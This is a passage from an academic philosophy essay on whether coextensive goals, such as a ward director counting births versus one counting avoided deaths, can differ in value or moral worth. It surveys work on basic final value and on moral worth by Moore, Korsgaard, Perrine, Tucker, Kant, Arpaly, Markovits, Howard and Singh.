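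It can be hard to tell whether a person holds a goal as an end. In *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, Perrine (2023) suggests looking at what triggers the person's attitude towards it. To value something for its own sake, a person must be disposed to favour it when considering it apart from its effects and any larger situation it belongs to. Perrine rejects the view that people value a thing for its own sake when they don't value it for the sake of anything else, partly because people can value the same thing in both ways. He also gives the example of his cat, who likes things but is too unsophisticated to like one thing for the sake of another, and who doesn't seem to value anything for its own sake either.

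This suggests a test for the director, who can imagine a ward where nobody dies while leaving aside the children who live. If the director still welcomes the thought, the absence of deaths may be one of the director's ends. If the director is indifferent to it, the director's end was always for the children to live. The director can take this test even if the two always occur together in practice, because it only requires thinking about one without the other.

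### Moore, Korsgaard and value for its own sake

The British philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a similar test for value itself. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he advised readers to consider which things they would judge good if those things existed "in absolute isolation". The absence of death does not seem to pass this test, because an empty universe has no deaths and few people would call it good. A universe containing only a happy life seems much better. The test is harder to apply to the badness of death, because nobody can die in a universe where nobody has lived.

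Moore later gave a reason for relying on isolation. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), he held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic nature, so it can't change with the thing's environment. He thought people almost always confused this with the claim that value is objective. If "better" meant "favoured by evolution", for example, there would be an objective answer to which type of human being was better, but that answer could change with the environment.

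The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983) that this tradition had confused two distinctions. One is between ends and means, and the other is between the value a thing has because of its intrinsic properties and the value it has because of its relations to other things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard thought a thing could be good as an end because of its relations. Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which is good for its own sake because of the role it plays in our lives.

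Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, agree with Korsgaard's conclusion but not with her argument for it. She asks whether the source of a thing's value lies inside or outside it, and they find the word "source" ambiguous. It can refer to the features that make the thing good, or to whatever makes those features count. In chess, for example, the position on the board makes a move legal, but only because people have adopted the conventions of the game. In the same way, our preferences might be what gives an object value even though we prefer it purely for its internal features. They also use examples like a dress of Princess Diana's to show that a relation can itself make something good. People value the dress because it belonged to her, and they needn't be using it to get anything else.

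A defender of the deaths director can use this idea to argue that the absence of deaths on a ward where a thousand children were at risk might be good for its own sake because of its relation to that danger, even though the absence of deaths in an empty universe is worthless. Moore's test would not detect this value, because isolating the absence removes the relation.

In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, the philosopher Miles Tucker replies to arguments of this kind. He points out that if final value is the value a thing has as an end, dresses and frying pans can't have it. An end is something a person tries to make the case, and nobody can make a dress the case, so only states of affairs can be ends. When a state seems to be good only on some condition, we can include the condition in the state. For example, if a friendship is good only when it makes both friends happy, Tucker thinks we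 should attribute the value to their happy friendship, which contains everything needed to explain it. Attributing value to the friendship as well would count one good twice.

If we apply this to the ward, the state that is good for its own sake is something like "a thousand children were in danger, none of them died, and so they are alive". Because this state includes the children's lives, a director who valued all of it would no longer care only about the absence of death.

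Hurka doubts that much depends on how philosophers define "intrinsic", since they can make any claim with a looser definition that they can make with Moore's strict one. That seems right for the two directors. Both sides can ask, in their own terms, the important question of whether the absence of deaths is good apart from the lives that go with it.

Theories on which desire creates value pose a more serious threat. Hurka describes a version on which whatever a person desires as an end is good for that person, and there is nothing to say about what anyone's fundamental desires should be. No terminal goal could then be mistaken. Someone who wanted certificates above all else could be wrong only about matters of fact. So the view that a terminal goal can have the wrong object requires some values that don't depend on what the person wants. Many philosophers believe in such values, partly because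 they think a life spent plugged into a machine that supplies illusory experiences would be bad even for someone who wanted it.

### Counting the same good twice

Suppose a child's pleasure one afternoon is worth 10. Now consider the state in which the child has that pleasure and it is either raining or not raining. This state obtains in exactly the same circumstances as the pleasure and seems equally good. If both count toward the total, the afternoon is worth 20. Adding "and it is either Tuesday or not Tuesday" creates a third state and raises the total to 30, and one could add such clauses indefinitely.

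Ordinary combinations of goods cause the same double counting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a whole contains three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, so it should be worth 60. But it also contains three pairs of those goods, worth 30, 40 and 50, and adding them brings the total to 180. On the maternity ward, 994 births worth 1 each total 994, but if each death avoided counts as a separate good of the same size, the total is 1,988.

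To avoid this, philosophers distinguish basic from non-basic terminal value. Only states with basic value go into the sum. Other states can also be good for their own sake, but only because of the basic ones, so they aren't counted again. Perrine (2018), in *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, gives the example of visiting one's family over the holidays. The visit is good because of the time spent with relatives, not because of the night in a hotel. The visit includes that time together, whereas a means would cause it.

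If two equivalent states can differ in whether they are basic, that difference might explain how one of two coextensive goals could be better than the other. Whether they can differ in this way depends on what makes a state basic, and there are at least five accounts of that.

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman was one of the first to see the need for the distinction, in 1967, but he did not define basic value precisely. He also thought that several theories of what is basically good might support the same judgements about what is desirable, and that choosing one of them would then be arbitrary. This would weaken criticism of the deaths director, because there may be no fact for the director to be wrong about if a theory on which births are basic supports all the same judgements as one on which avoided deaths are basic.

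Warren Quinn proposed in 1974 that basic value belongs to logically simple propositions that place a particular sentient individual at a particular point on a scale such as happiness or virtue. This includes the pleasure but excludes the pleasure with the clause about rain. However, Tucker (2024) notes in *States of affairs and our connection with the good* that Quinn also took propositions to be sets of possible worlds, though perhaps only as a model. The pleasure and its rainy-or-not version would then be the same proposition, so they couldn't differ in value or in being basic, and their value would count only once. This solves the problem of the extra 10, but it is hard to combine with the requirement of simplicity, because a set of worlds has no logical form.

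In *Basic Intrinsic Value* (2000), Fred Feldman says that a basic state simply attributes one of the core valuable properties to something, with all the essential information and nothing extraneous. The clause about rain is extraneous, so the longer state isn't basic. It can still have a value of 10, as long as nobody adds that 10 to the total. So on Feldman's account, two equivalent states can be equally good even though only one is basic. Perrine objects that Feldman never explains what the information is essential for. Suppose George enjoys a beer after work. "George has some pleasure", "George has some pleasure in his beer" and "George has a great deal of pleasure in his beer" all describe the same episode, and Feldman doesn't explain why at most one of them can be basic.

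Zimmerman goes further and thinks that some states have no intrinsic value, not even a value of zero. In his 1983 paper he considers the state in which either there are rocks or Smith is pleased to degree 1,000,000. This state can't be worth 500,000, since it obtains whenever there are rocks. It can't be neutral either, because the state in which there are rocks and Smith isn't pleased to that degree would also be neutral, yet it is obviously more reasonable to promote the "either/or" state than that one. Zimmerman concludes that we needn't give the "either/or" state any value. It can still be worth promoting for the chance that something good will come with it.

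Zimmerman later defined a basic state, roughly, as one that has value although none of its proper parts does, and argued that disjunctive and negative states never have intrinsic value. On this view, equivalent states can differ in value. The child's pleasure is equivalent to "either the child has that pleasure and it is raining, or the child has that pleasure and it isn't raining". The pleasure has a value of 10, but the longer state has none because it is disjunctive. The state "the child has that pleasure, and it is raining or not" has the pleasure as a part, so it can be good but not basic.

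Perrine objects that a basic good can have good parts. Suppose it is basically good that Tully acted kindly, from a stable trait, with an amount of benevolence proportionate to the act. Part of that state is that he acted kindly from a stable trait with some amount of benevolence, which also seems good. If so, Zimmerman's definition is too strict. Perrine instead counts information as relevant if it changes which attitudes are fitting. Learning that George's pleasure was great rather than slight is relevant because it makes a stronger response fitting, while learning that he had it on a Tuesday is not. On this view, a basic state attributes a property with all the relevant information and no irrelevant information, and has no proper part that does the same.

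On Perrine's account, adding the clause about rain doesn't change which attitudes are fitting. The longer state is as good as the pleasure, but it isn't basic. So Perrine, like Feldman, holds that equivalent states can differ in whether they are basic but not in value.

The case against the deaths director depends largely on which of these accounts is right. If Zimmerman is right that negative states have no intrinsic value, the director is plainly mistaken to value the absence of deaths for its own sake. If Perrine is right, the absence of deaths might be good non-basically, because of the lives that go with it. The director's attitude would then be fitting, since Perrine thinks it is fitting to favour anything with terminal value for its own sake, whether or not that value is basic.

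Suppose someone values, for its own sake, the state in which their child is happy and it is either raining or not raining. This is peculiar, but it is hard to see it as a moral failing, even though a critic could insist, with some appeal, that people ought to value things for the features that make them good. The certificate director seems worse because certificates have no terminal value, basic or otherwise. That example therefore supports a difference in worth between valuing something good and valuing something that isn't good, but it gives much less support to a difference between valuing a basic good and valuing an equivalent good that isn't basic.

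### Whether an absence can be good

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing has terminal value. Chisholm, Feldman and many others attribute it to abstract states of affairs, which are rather like propositions and exist whether or not they obtain. For example, the state of affairs in which everyone is happy exists even though many people are miserable.

Tucker thinks this is backwards. He starts with an objection from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. If the state in which everyone is happy exists whether or not it obtains, and obtaining doesn't change its intrinsic nature, then it should be good now. But it isn't good that everyone is happy, because not everyone is. Tucker's own first argument is that abstract states represent our lives and relationships, and it would be strange if the representations had value while the lives had none. His second is that an abstract state seems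 to get its value from whatever makes it obtain. A world where everyone is happy is better with many people in it than with one, although the same abstract state obtains in both.

Tucker concludes that only concrete facts have intrinsic value. A concrete fact consists of particular things having properties or standing in relations, as when Lucy is pleased. Such facts exist at particular times and places, and they have effects. Tucker denies that there are negative facts, so when nobody is pleased, the absence of pleasure is not a further thing in the world that we can evaluate. He takes "it is better for someone to be pleased than for no one to be pleased" to mean that someone's being pleased would have positive value. He reads "it is better for someone to be pleased than for no one to suffer" the same way, so he does not treat the absence of suffering as a good that competes with pleasure.

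If Tucker is right, a year without deaths contains a thousand living children but no fact of deathlessness for the deaths director to value. A death, however, happens to someone, so it can be a fact, and perhaps a bad one. The charitable interpretation is therefore that the director thinks deaths are bad and wants there to be none, not that the director thinks their absence is good. On this interpretation the director makes no false judgement about absences, and the only possible complaint is that the director ignores the value of the children's lives.

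Assigning value to abstract states does little to help the deaths director's case. Any state has a negation, so "no child died" is at least a candidate for value. But Chisholm held that the negation of a good state is neutral rather than bad, and Zimmerman agrees, since it doesn't follow from Smith's not being enormously pleased that Smith is enormously displeased. By the same reasoning, the negation of a bad state should be neutral rather than good.

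How finely one divides the bearers of value does make a difference. Some philosophers attribute value to events and count everything that happens at one time and place as one event. Tucker points out that Lucy's being pleased and Lucy's being pleased that Linus is in pain could then be the same event. Either the two would be equally good, or one event would have different values under different descriptions, and he finds neither acceptable. Abstract states and Tucker's facts are both fine-grained enough to distinguish the two. It is much more controversial whether they can distinguish things that are equivalent in every possible situation.

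### Saving a life and creating one

The births director thinks about lives added, and the deaths director thinks about lives lost. If creating a life and preventing a death are the same kind of good, it shouldn't matter much which one a person has in mind.

The simplest reason to think that saving a life and creating one are the same kind of good is that both lead to more life. Suppose a doctor can treat a newborn who will otherwise die, or help a couple conceive a child they would otherwise not have. Either child would have eighty good years, and the effects on everyone else are equal. Someone who compares the two acts by adding up the good in people's lives will rank them equally. Rachels (1998) accepts an important part of this reasoning in *Hedonic Value*, where he argues that even the pleasure of potential people matters, so a person's future pleasure is a reason to create her.

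Most people would treat the newborn, and many think that mosquito nets are a better use of charity than fertility clinics, even if each would add the same number of years. One explanation is that death is bad in itself, not only because of the years it takes away, since it can also cut short plans and projects, for example. But a newborn has no plans, so this explanation is weakest in the case where the maternity directors need it. The badness of a painless death also has a limit. If it outweighed the good in a short, happy life, it would have been better for the person never to have lived, which is hard to believe.

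A more promising explanation is that we have reasons to do things for the sake of particular people, as well as reasons to make the world better. The newborn exists and will lose everything if the doctor does nothing, but if the couple don't conceive, nobody misses out. Someone can accept this and still think it good to create happy people. They might, for instance, give a weight of 1 to the good of a life and another 1 to the claim of someone who already exists, so that saving a life counts for 2 and creating one for 1.

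The same division appears when one person replaces another. Suppose one person could live for eighty years, or two people could live for forty years each, with the second born when the first dies painlessly. If every year is equally good, both cases contain eighty good years. Anyone who would be sorry to see the first person die at forty must therefore value something besides the total number of good years.

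Whether bads matter more than equal goods is a separate question. Hurka notes that Bentham and the English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a pain is exactly as bad as a pleasure of the same intensity is good. Others think pain is worse than pleasure is good, and the most extreme think pleasure isn't good at all. As Hurka says, the extreme view implies that a life with many intense pleasures and a few mild pains isn't worth living. He finds the moderate view more plausible. It holds that preventing a pain is more important than providing an equal pleasure, but not infinitely more important.

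These asymmetrical views give the deaths director little support, because they are about pain, and death isn't a pain. On most accounts, death is bad mainly because of the good life it takes away. Someone who thinks pleasure isn't good will think death takes away less, and will need another reason to mind a painless death. The moderate view gives the director a reason to worry more about painful deaths and grieving parents, but no reason to regard the children's lives as merely the absence of a loss.

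The distinction between saving and creating helps the deaths director more. The thousand pregnancies are under way, and near the end of a pregnancy many people would say there is already a child to save. If they are right, a director who thinks of each live birth as one more life in the world is treating saving a child as creating one, and leaves out the child's own claim to be saved. The deaths director at least thinks of the child as someone who could be lost.

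But a count of deaths leaves out something similar. If one child dies and another survives who would otherwise have died, d and b both stay the same. A person who cared about the children individually would mind the first child's death and be glad of the second's survival, and wouldn't think one made up for the other. They could still run the ward exactly as the two directors do, since they might choose to save as many children as possible when they couldn't save them all. But they would value each child's survival for its own sake.

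## The view that worth depends on the reason a goal is pursued

A director who cared about each child could make all the same decisions as one who only wanted good figures, yet most people would give the caring director more credit. The classic example of a right action that doesn't earn this kind of credit comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price, even customers who would be easy to cheat, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant accepts that the shopkeeper does the right thing, but denies that his action has moral worth.

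Suppose another shopkeeper on the same street charges fair prices because she thinks customers deserve honest treatment. The goals "make the most profit" and "deal honestly" are coextensive as long as honesty is profitable, because both lead to the same prices. Howard, in *One Desire Too Many*, explains the difference in worth partly by luck. Kant's shopkeeper would give the wrong change if that were better for business, so it is only luck that the most profitable action is also the honest one. Kant called the connection between such motives and morality "only very contingent and precarious".

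Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* (2002) that the shopkeeper's honesty would still seem accidental even if his profit motive reliably led him to do what is right. She imagines a world in which an invisible hand ensures that people who seek profit act rightly. She compares the shopkeeper to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal. That reader has chosen an excellent novel, but not for any reason that would interest a critic.

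A kind motive isn't enough for moral worth either. In *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, Singh describes Dora, who goes to a concert because she has misleading evidence that the proceeds will go to charity. Going is right because she promised a friend she would, but she has forgotten the promise. Dora deserves some credit for her generosity, but none for keeping her promise. Moral worth therefore requires some connection between a person's motive and the rightness of the act, which is separate from whether the motive has good effects.

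Markets could have worked differently, and the shopkeeper would then have cheated. The invisible hand therefore does not show that two goals can differ in worth when they have the same outcomes in every possible situation. A harder test would compare two goals that meet that condition.

### Goals that can never come apart

Suppose utilitarianism is true, so that an act is right just when, and because, it maximises well-being. Philosophers usually assume that a basic moral principle like this holds in every possible situation if it holds at all. If so, the same acts satisfy the goals "do what is right" and "do what maximises well-being" in every possible situation.

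In *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, Howard imagines that this theory is true and that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jules happens to do something that maximises pleasure, feels a warm tingle, and wants to do more acts of that kind. Under the theory, these are exactly the right acts, but Jules isn't thinking about right and wrong. Howard holds that Jules can want to do what maximises pleasure without wanting to do what is right, because the two desires involve different concepts. In the same way, a person could want to adopt a woodchuck but not a groundhog, although woodchucks are groundhogs.

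Stalnaker would say that Jules has one desire here, since no possible action could serve one goal and not the other. Anyone who thinks the two goals deserve different amounts of credit has to reject this and accept that desires are hyperintensional. Utilitarians themselves seem to need a distinction of this kind, since they think an act is right because it maximises well-being, not the other way round.

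### Rightness, or what makes acts right

Philosophers disagree about which of these two goals gives an action moral worth. Arpaly favours concern for the features that make an act right, as does Julia Markovits in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). If utilitarianism is true, the relevant feature is the act's effect on well-being. Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King favour concern for rightness itself, as Kant did on the usual reading.

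Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's novel. Huck believes this is stealing from Jim's owner and resolves to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't do it. If Huck were only squeamish, he would deserve no credit. On Arpaly's reading, he can't turn Jim in because he has come to see him as a person like himself. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he acts for the reason that makes his act right, even though he doesn't believe it is right.

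She contrasts Huck with Ron, an extremist who would like to kill a woman called Tamara. Ron thinks it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew but not generally wrong to kill people. Tamara is Jewish, so he doesn't kill her. He does the right thing because he wants to do what is right, but Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

Michael Smith made a more sweeping complaint in *The Moral Problem* (1994, quoted in Tal and Tierney's 2023 *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*). Smith wrote that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends. He called it "a fetish or moral vice" to care about everything else only for the sake of doing what is right. Smith drew on Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. Williams thought the man has one thought too many if he saves his wife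 only after working out that an impartial moral theory permits it.

Williams's example suggests that concern for rightness can crowd out something better, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the concern itself. Howard's explanation is that to call an act right is to give a verdict on the strength of the moral reasons for it. Wanting rightness apart from those reasons is like wanting a cheap plastic trophy without caring whether you are the champion.

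This comparison is weaker when neither goal can be achieved without the other. A person can get a trophy by stealing it, but if utilitarianism is necessarily true, anyone who does what is right also maximises well-being, which is what matters. The objection must therefore be that someone who aims at rightness values the act for the wrong feature, and a consequentialist may doubt that this is a moral failing.

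Singh thinks philosophers exaggerate the charge of fetishism, because a person can care about acting rightly without being obsessed with it. A critic also argued in 2026 that the charge applies to Smith's own side. Someone who wants to do whatever relieves suffering and someone who wants to do whatever is right both care about a type of act, and both may be detached from the particular act they are performing. If that is correct, the charge gives no reason to prefer one goal to the other.

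Howard sets out, in order to reject it, Sliwa's argument that moral worth requires being motivated by rightness itself. In Sliwa's example, Jean's friend has missed her bus and will be late for an important meeting, so Jean drives her to work to spare her the embarrassment. We can suppose that this is what makes the lift right. But sparing her friend embarrassment would not have been enough to make it right if Jean had had to leave a neighbour to die, so Sliwa thinks it is a fluke that Jean did the right thing. Barbara Herman had made a similar point about a helpful person who unwittingly helps an art thief struggling with a heavy painting. Sliwa concludes that an action has moral worth only if the agent wants to do what is right and knows that this action is right. Johnson King doesn't require knowledge, but she does require the agent to do the right thing deliberately.

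Sliwa's argument does not apply to the utilitarian case. An act can spare a friend embarrassment without being right, but if utilitarianism is necessarily true, an act that maximises well-being must be right. So someone who aims to maximise well-being and succeeds has not done the right thing through this kind of luck. Johnson King's condition still distinguishes the goal of maximising well-being from the goal of doing what is right, because a person can deliberately do one thing without deliberately doing something equivalent. For example, a child can deliberately draw a figure with three sides without thinking about its angles.

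So the two camps would give the credit to different people, but both assume that caring about rightness differs from caring about well-being, even if no possible act could achieve one without the other. This agreement is only weak evidence that goals with the same outcomes can differ in worth, because most of the examples that persuade each camp, including Jean and the shopkeeper, involve goals that can be achieved separately.

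Howard proposes a compromise in which a good person wants to do acts of the right kind because of the features that make them right, but needn't think of them as right. Kant's shopkeeper fails this test because he wants profit. Anyone who cares about rightness but not about what makes acts right also fails it. Howard is unusually open that the compromise depends on contestable claims about when a person can want one thing without wanting an equivalent one, and for that reason he doesn't fully endorse it.

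### Matching motives to moral reasons

Markovits gives a precise version of the view that moral worth depends on acting for the features that make an act right. She distinguishes a person's motivating reasons, the considerations the person acts on, from the reasons that morally justify the act. According to her Coincident Reasons Thesis, an action has moral worth if and only if the two coincide. In a passage that Toppinen quotes in *From Duty for the Right Reasons*, Markovits explains that a worthy motive consists of the reasons why the moral law requires the act, rather than the fact "that the moral law requires it".

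On this thesis, the directors' credit depends on why it is right to hire the extra midwife. Suppose it is right because four children who would have died will live. A director who hires her for that reason acts with moral worth. A director who is thinking only of four more entries in the birth figures, or only of four fewer in the death figures, does not. The thesis favours births over deaths, or the reverse, only if one does more than the other to explain why hiring the midwife is right.

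Markovits counts only non-instrumental reasons, to exclude people like the man who rescues a child from a burning building for a reward. Howard, in *The Goals of Moral Worth*, objects that this excludes too much. A person who gives to Oxfam purely as a means of relieving world hunger can deserve full credit, even if a freak storm sinks the ship carrying the food. Howard thinks the credit depends on whether the goal behind the donation is good. If Howard is right, goals held only as means don't add or remove any credit of their own. A director who wants more births and a director who wants fewer deaths would deserve equal credit if both want this so that the children can live.

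Another objection is to Markovits's view that a worthy motive should match the moral reasons in strength as well as content. Moral reasons have two kinds of strength. Their justifying strength is how much they can make permissible, and their requiring strength is how much they can make obligatory. The fact that a stranger will die without a kidney can justify a large sacrifice without requiring anyone to make it. A motive has only one kind of strength, which is how strongly it moves a person, so it can't match both.

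One could amend the thesis so that a motive has to match only a reason's requiring strength. But the reason to give a stranger a kidney has little requiring strength, so the motive of a donor who felt it very strongly would match it poorly. That donor would earn less credit than someone who did only what morality requires. To avoid this, Markovits would have to deny that anyone can go beyond what morality requires.

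Fearnley (2022), in *Moral Worth, Right Reasons and Counterfactual Motives*, also argues that the right-reasons view fails to capture degrees of worth. This is a serious difficulty for an account of how much credit people deserve, but less of a problem for the claim that coextensive goals can differ in worth. That claim needs only the part of the thesis about what the reasons are, because two people can care equally strongly and still act on different considerations.

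Markovits also uses her account to argue against utilitarianism, since she thinks the two together have implausible implications. Suppose a woman pulls a drowning child out of a river because the child needs help, without thinking about total well-being. If the rescue is right because it maximises well-being, she has not acted for the reason that makes it right, so under the thesis her act has no moral worth.

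A utilitarian can answer that "maximises well-being" only summarises what makes acts right. On this view, the rescue is right because this particular child would otherwise have drowned, so the woman acts for exactly the right reason. But then someone who cares only about total well-being seems open to the same criticism as Smith's fetishist, because both care about a summary of the reasons and not about the reasons themselves.

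### Doing the right thing by accident

Singh thinks both camps give credit to people who do the right thing by accident. He describes a surgeon, Jack, who sees a snake bite a stranger and cuts the wound to drain the venom. This is the right thing to do, partly because it drains the venom, but Jack does it because draining venom fascinates him. Like the director who loves birth certificates, he responds to a feature with no moral importance of its own.

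In another version, Jack likes saving lives in the way he previously liked draining venom. He still sees nothing morally significant in what he is doing and has no concern for doing the right thing. Singh argues that Jack deserves no more credit in this case, because the two cases are morally the same from Jack's point of view.

Singh's other examples involve incomplete or mistaken moral concern. Anna, who cares about telling the truth but not at all about her friend's feelings, tells her friend a painful truth, which happens to be right on balance. Simon helps a friend move house because it is the right thing to do, but he believes that morality consists of benefiting one's friends and harming one's enemies. Anna is motivated by a feature that makes her act right, and Simon is motivated by concern for rightness, but it seems lucky that either acted rightly.

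Singh's solution is to require both concerns and connect them. On his account, an action has moral worth if and only if the agent does it for sufficient moral reasons "as such". Sufficient reasons are strong enough to make the act right, and acting on them as such means acting on them because one takes them to be strong enough. Singh thinks Huck can meet this condition, since Huck may tacitly recognise that Jim's being a person is a moral reason to help him, even though he would never say so.

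If Singh is right, neither of the two utilitarian goals is enough by itself, and a person needs to care about well-being because it matters morally. Someone who maximises well-being as a kind of hobby is like Jack, and someone who wants to do right but is badly mistaken about what that involves is like Simon.

The example of Anna gives this conclusion little support in the utilitarian case. Her fault is that she ignores one of the things that matter, but if utilitarianism is true, a person who cares about everyone's well-being ignores nothing that matters. The argument therefore depends on the example of Jack's interest in saving lives, and Singh's verdict on Jack is hard to accept. If Jack wants the stranger to live for the stranger's own sake, he has much of what we usually admire in a rescuer. Comparing his concern to a fascination with venom makes it sound colder than it needs to be.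 Jack may lack only the thought that his concern is a moral one, and Arpaly would deny that he needs that thought.

### Putting goals into reasons

Howard defends the idea that acting for the right reasons is sufficient for moral worth, but he thinks most philosophers are wrong about what reasons are. They usually identify a reason with a fact, while Howard argues that a reason for action is a pair consisting of a fact and a goal.

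Howard's main example involves two people who give to charity because it will help people in need. The altruist wants to help them, while the egoist cares only about the pleasant tingle that comes from helping. Both give because of the same fact, so if reasons are facts, they act for the same reason and should get the same credit. On Howard's proposal, they act for different reasons, because the altruist's reason pairs that fact with the goal of helping and the egoist's pairs it with the goal of feeling pleasure.

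Howard also has an argument for these pairs that doesn't depend on judgements about credit. Suppose you must give $100 to either a charity that helps the poor or one that promotes equality. They do equal good, so morally you may choose either. You also enjoy helping the poor, so the fact that the first charity helps them is both a moral reason and a self-interested reason to choose it. If the reason is simply the fact, counting it at its full weight wrongly makes the first charity morally compulsory, and leaving it out because it is self-interested wrongly makes the second compulsory. If reasons are pairs, we can count the fact paired with the goal of helping and leave out the same fact paired with the goal of enjoying yourself.

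The altruist's goal could be achieved without the egoist's, since the egoist might stop feeling the tingle. Howard also discusses a case from Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder that comes closer to necessary coextension. Suppose that pain is identical to the firing of nerve fibres called c-fibres. An alien finds this firing unpleasant, like fingernails on a chalkboard, and gives to charity to reduce it. An altruist gives to the same charity to help people in need. If the altruist's aim is to reduce pain, the two goals are necessarily coextensive, but the altruist still seems to deserve credit that the alien does not.

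The two goals in this example may have different outcomes after all. If the firing bothers the alien, the alien may really want relief for itself, which it could also get by moving out of range. To avoid this, we have to imagine an alien that wants less firing as an end in itself, wherever it happens and whether or not it bothers anyone. Such an alien would be very strange, and it is hard to know how far to trust our reactions to it.

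Arpaly and Schroeder explain the difference by the concepts each person uses. In their view, a person with good will must want what is right or good under the concepts of the correct moral theory. Howard thinks this requirement is too strict. He imagines two donors who accept rival moral theories, at most one of which is true. He thinks it would be harsh to deny one of them credit for helping the needy because she accepted the wrong theory, and says that both deserve credit if their goals are good.

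But it is doubtful whether good goals can explain what is wrong with the alien. If pain is c-fibre firing, and a goal is just a state of affairs that someone tries to bring about, then "less pain" and "less c-fibre firing" are the same goal, and Howard's pairs for the altruist and the alien are identical too. Howard mentions the worry that goals may be ambiguous in the same way as facts, and answers it in other work. His pairs explain the difference between the altruist and the egoist well, but to separate the altruist from the alien, he has to assume the claim in dispute, that goals can differ even when their outcomes can't.

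### Obeying God and doing good

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. A version of his question provides another pair of necessarily coextensive goals, "obey God" and "do what is good". If God exists in every possible situation and commands all good acts and no others, the two goals always require the same thing. Suppose two believers each visit a sick neighbour. Ruth goes because God commands it, and Peter goes because the neighbour is lonely and would be glad of the company.

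If God commands the visit because it is good, Peter is responding to what makes it good, while Ruth is relying on a perfectly accurate sign that it is good. On Markovits's thesis, Peter gets the credit, unless Ruth has some separate moral reason to obey, such as gratitude. If the visit is good only because God commands it, Ruth gets the credit instead, because she is responding to what makes it good, and the neighbour's loneliness isn't a reason at all until God makes it one.

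The goals are coextensive whichever answer to Socrates is correct, so their outcomes can't explain why the verdict changes. The answers differ on which feature explains the other. For someone who finds these verdicts plausible, the example is better evidence than the shopkeeper, because we cannot attribute the difference to situations in which God commands something bad, since there are none.

The answer also depends on whether Ruth obeys God as an end. If she obeys because she wants to do good and trusts God to know what is good, her obedience is a means, like following a doctor's advice, and on Howard's account she can deserve as much credit as Peter. If she obeys to get into heaven, she resembles Kant's shopkeeper. Her case is difficult only if she values obedience for its own sake.

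Even then, critics may suspect that our reactions have another explanation. Ruth could mistakenly come to believe that God had commanded her to do something cruel, and we might worry that she would do it.

### What people would do if they were mistaken

Arpaly's *Moral Worth: You Can't Have It Both Ways* uses mistakes of this kind to distinguish the two concerns. Diana cares about doing what is right, and Deirdre cares about the things that make acts right. Both have always acted well. Then a clever teacher convinces them that morality requires something they had rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses and may say that if this is wrong, she doesn't want to be right.

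Arpaly argues that at most one of these concerns can give an action moral worth. She assumes that we don't blame people who honestly tried, so a motive that gives right actions moral worth can't by itself produce blameworthy ones. But concern for rightness leads people with false moral beliefs to do terrible things. If it gives actions moral worth, an honest but false moral belief must excuse those people, much as a factual mistake would. Factual mistakes also take away credit, however. Eve is not to blame if she gives Sasha poison that she honestly believes is a vitamin, but she also deserves no esteem if she gives him a vitamin that she believes is poison. By the same reasoning, Huck would deserve no esteem for helping Jim, because he thinks it is wrong. Anyone who admires Huck for his concern for Jim must therefore deny that concern for rightness gives actions moral worth.

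Sliwa could resist the first step. On her account, concern for rightness gives an action moral worth only when the agent knows that the action is right, and nobody can know that a wrong act is right. She can therefore give Diana credit for her right actions without excusing an honest Nazi. Arpaly would object to making credit depend on knowledge, since she thinks a failure of intelligence never makes anyone a morally worse person.

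Tal and Tierney reach the opposite conclusion from Arpaly. They argue that both kinds of motive affect how much blame people deserve for wrong actions, and that praise for right actions should work the same way. The survey article *Moral Worth* also presents hybrid accounts as a possible way forward. If Tal and Tierney are right, a utilitarian who cared about both rightness and well-being might deserve more credit than one who cared only about well-being, even though the extra concern could never be a reason to choose a different act.

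The example of Diana and Deirdre also suggests an objection to the whole approach. If utilitarianism is true and they both know it, they will make the same choices in every situation. They differ only in what they would do if they were wrong about morality. Perhaps we admire one of them more only because of this difference, and would admire them equally if neither could be misled.

Philosophers' judgments of moral worth can't all be based on expected behaviour. If Deirdre cares about well-being, no false moral theory will stop her from promoting it, whereas Diana, who cares about doing what is right, may stop as soon as she believes one. Yet philosophers who favour rightness itself as a motive give the credit to Diana. Arpaly gives it to Deirdre, but not because Deirdre is more reliable. Arpaly denies that regularly producing right actions is enough to give a motive moral worth, and thinks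 that what the motive is about must be connected with morality in the right way.

We can test the objection by supposing that a guardian angel prevents Diana from ever acquiring a false moral belief. She and Deirdre will now act alike whatever any teacher says. It would be odd for someone who thought Deirdre deserved more credit to change their mind because of the angel, just as the invisible hand didn't make the shopkeeper's motive any better. A critic can answer that Diana would still go wrong if the angel left. That is true, but it is a fact about what Diana cares about, which the angel hasn't changed. A critic who relies on it has conceded that two people with necessarily coextensive goals can differ morally, and is only explaining what the difference is.

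The objection is harder to answer for a being that could never be mistaken. Suppose such a being always does what is right and knows exactly why it is right. It is hard to say what it would mean for this being to care about rightness rather than well-being, since it could never think of one without the other. The case for a difference in worth is much stronger for people, who can think about well-being without realising that it is what makes their actions right.

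## The view that what an agent intends affects what is permissible

Kant's shopkeeper deserves little credit for his fair prices, but he did nothing wrong by charging them. Some philosophers hold that in other cases an act can be wrong when done with one aim and permissible when done with another, even if the outcomes are the same. If so, one of two goals with the same outcomes could be less acceptable to act on, as well as less admirable.

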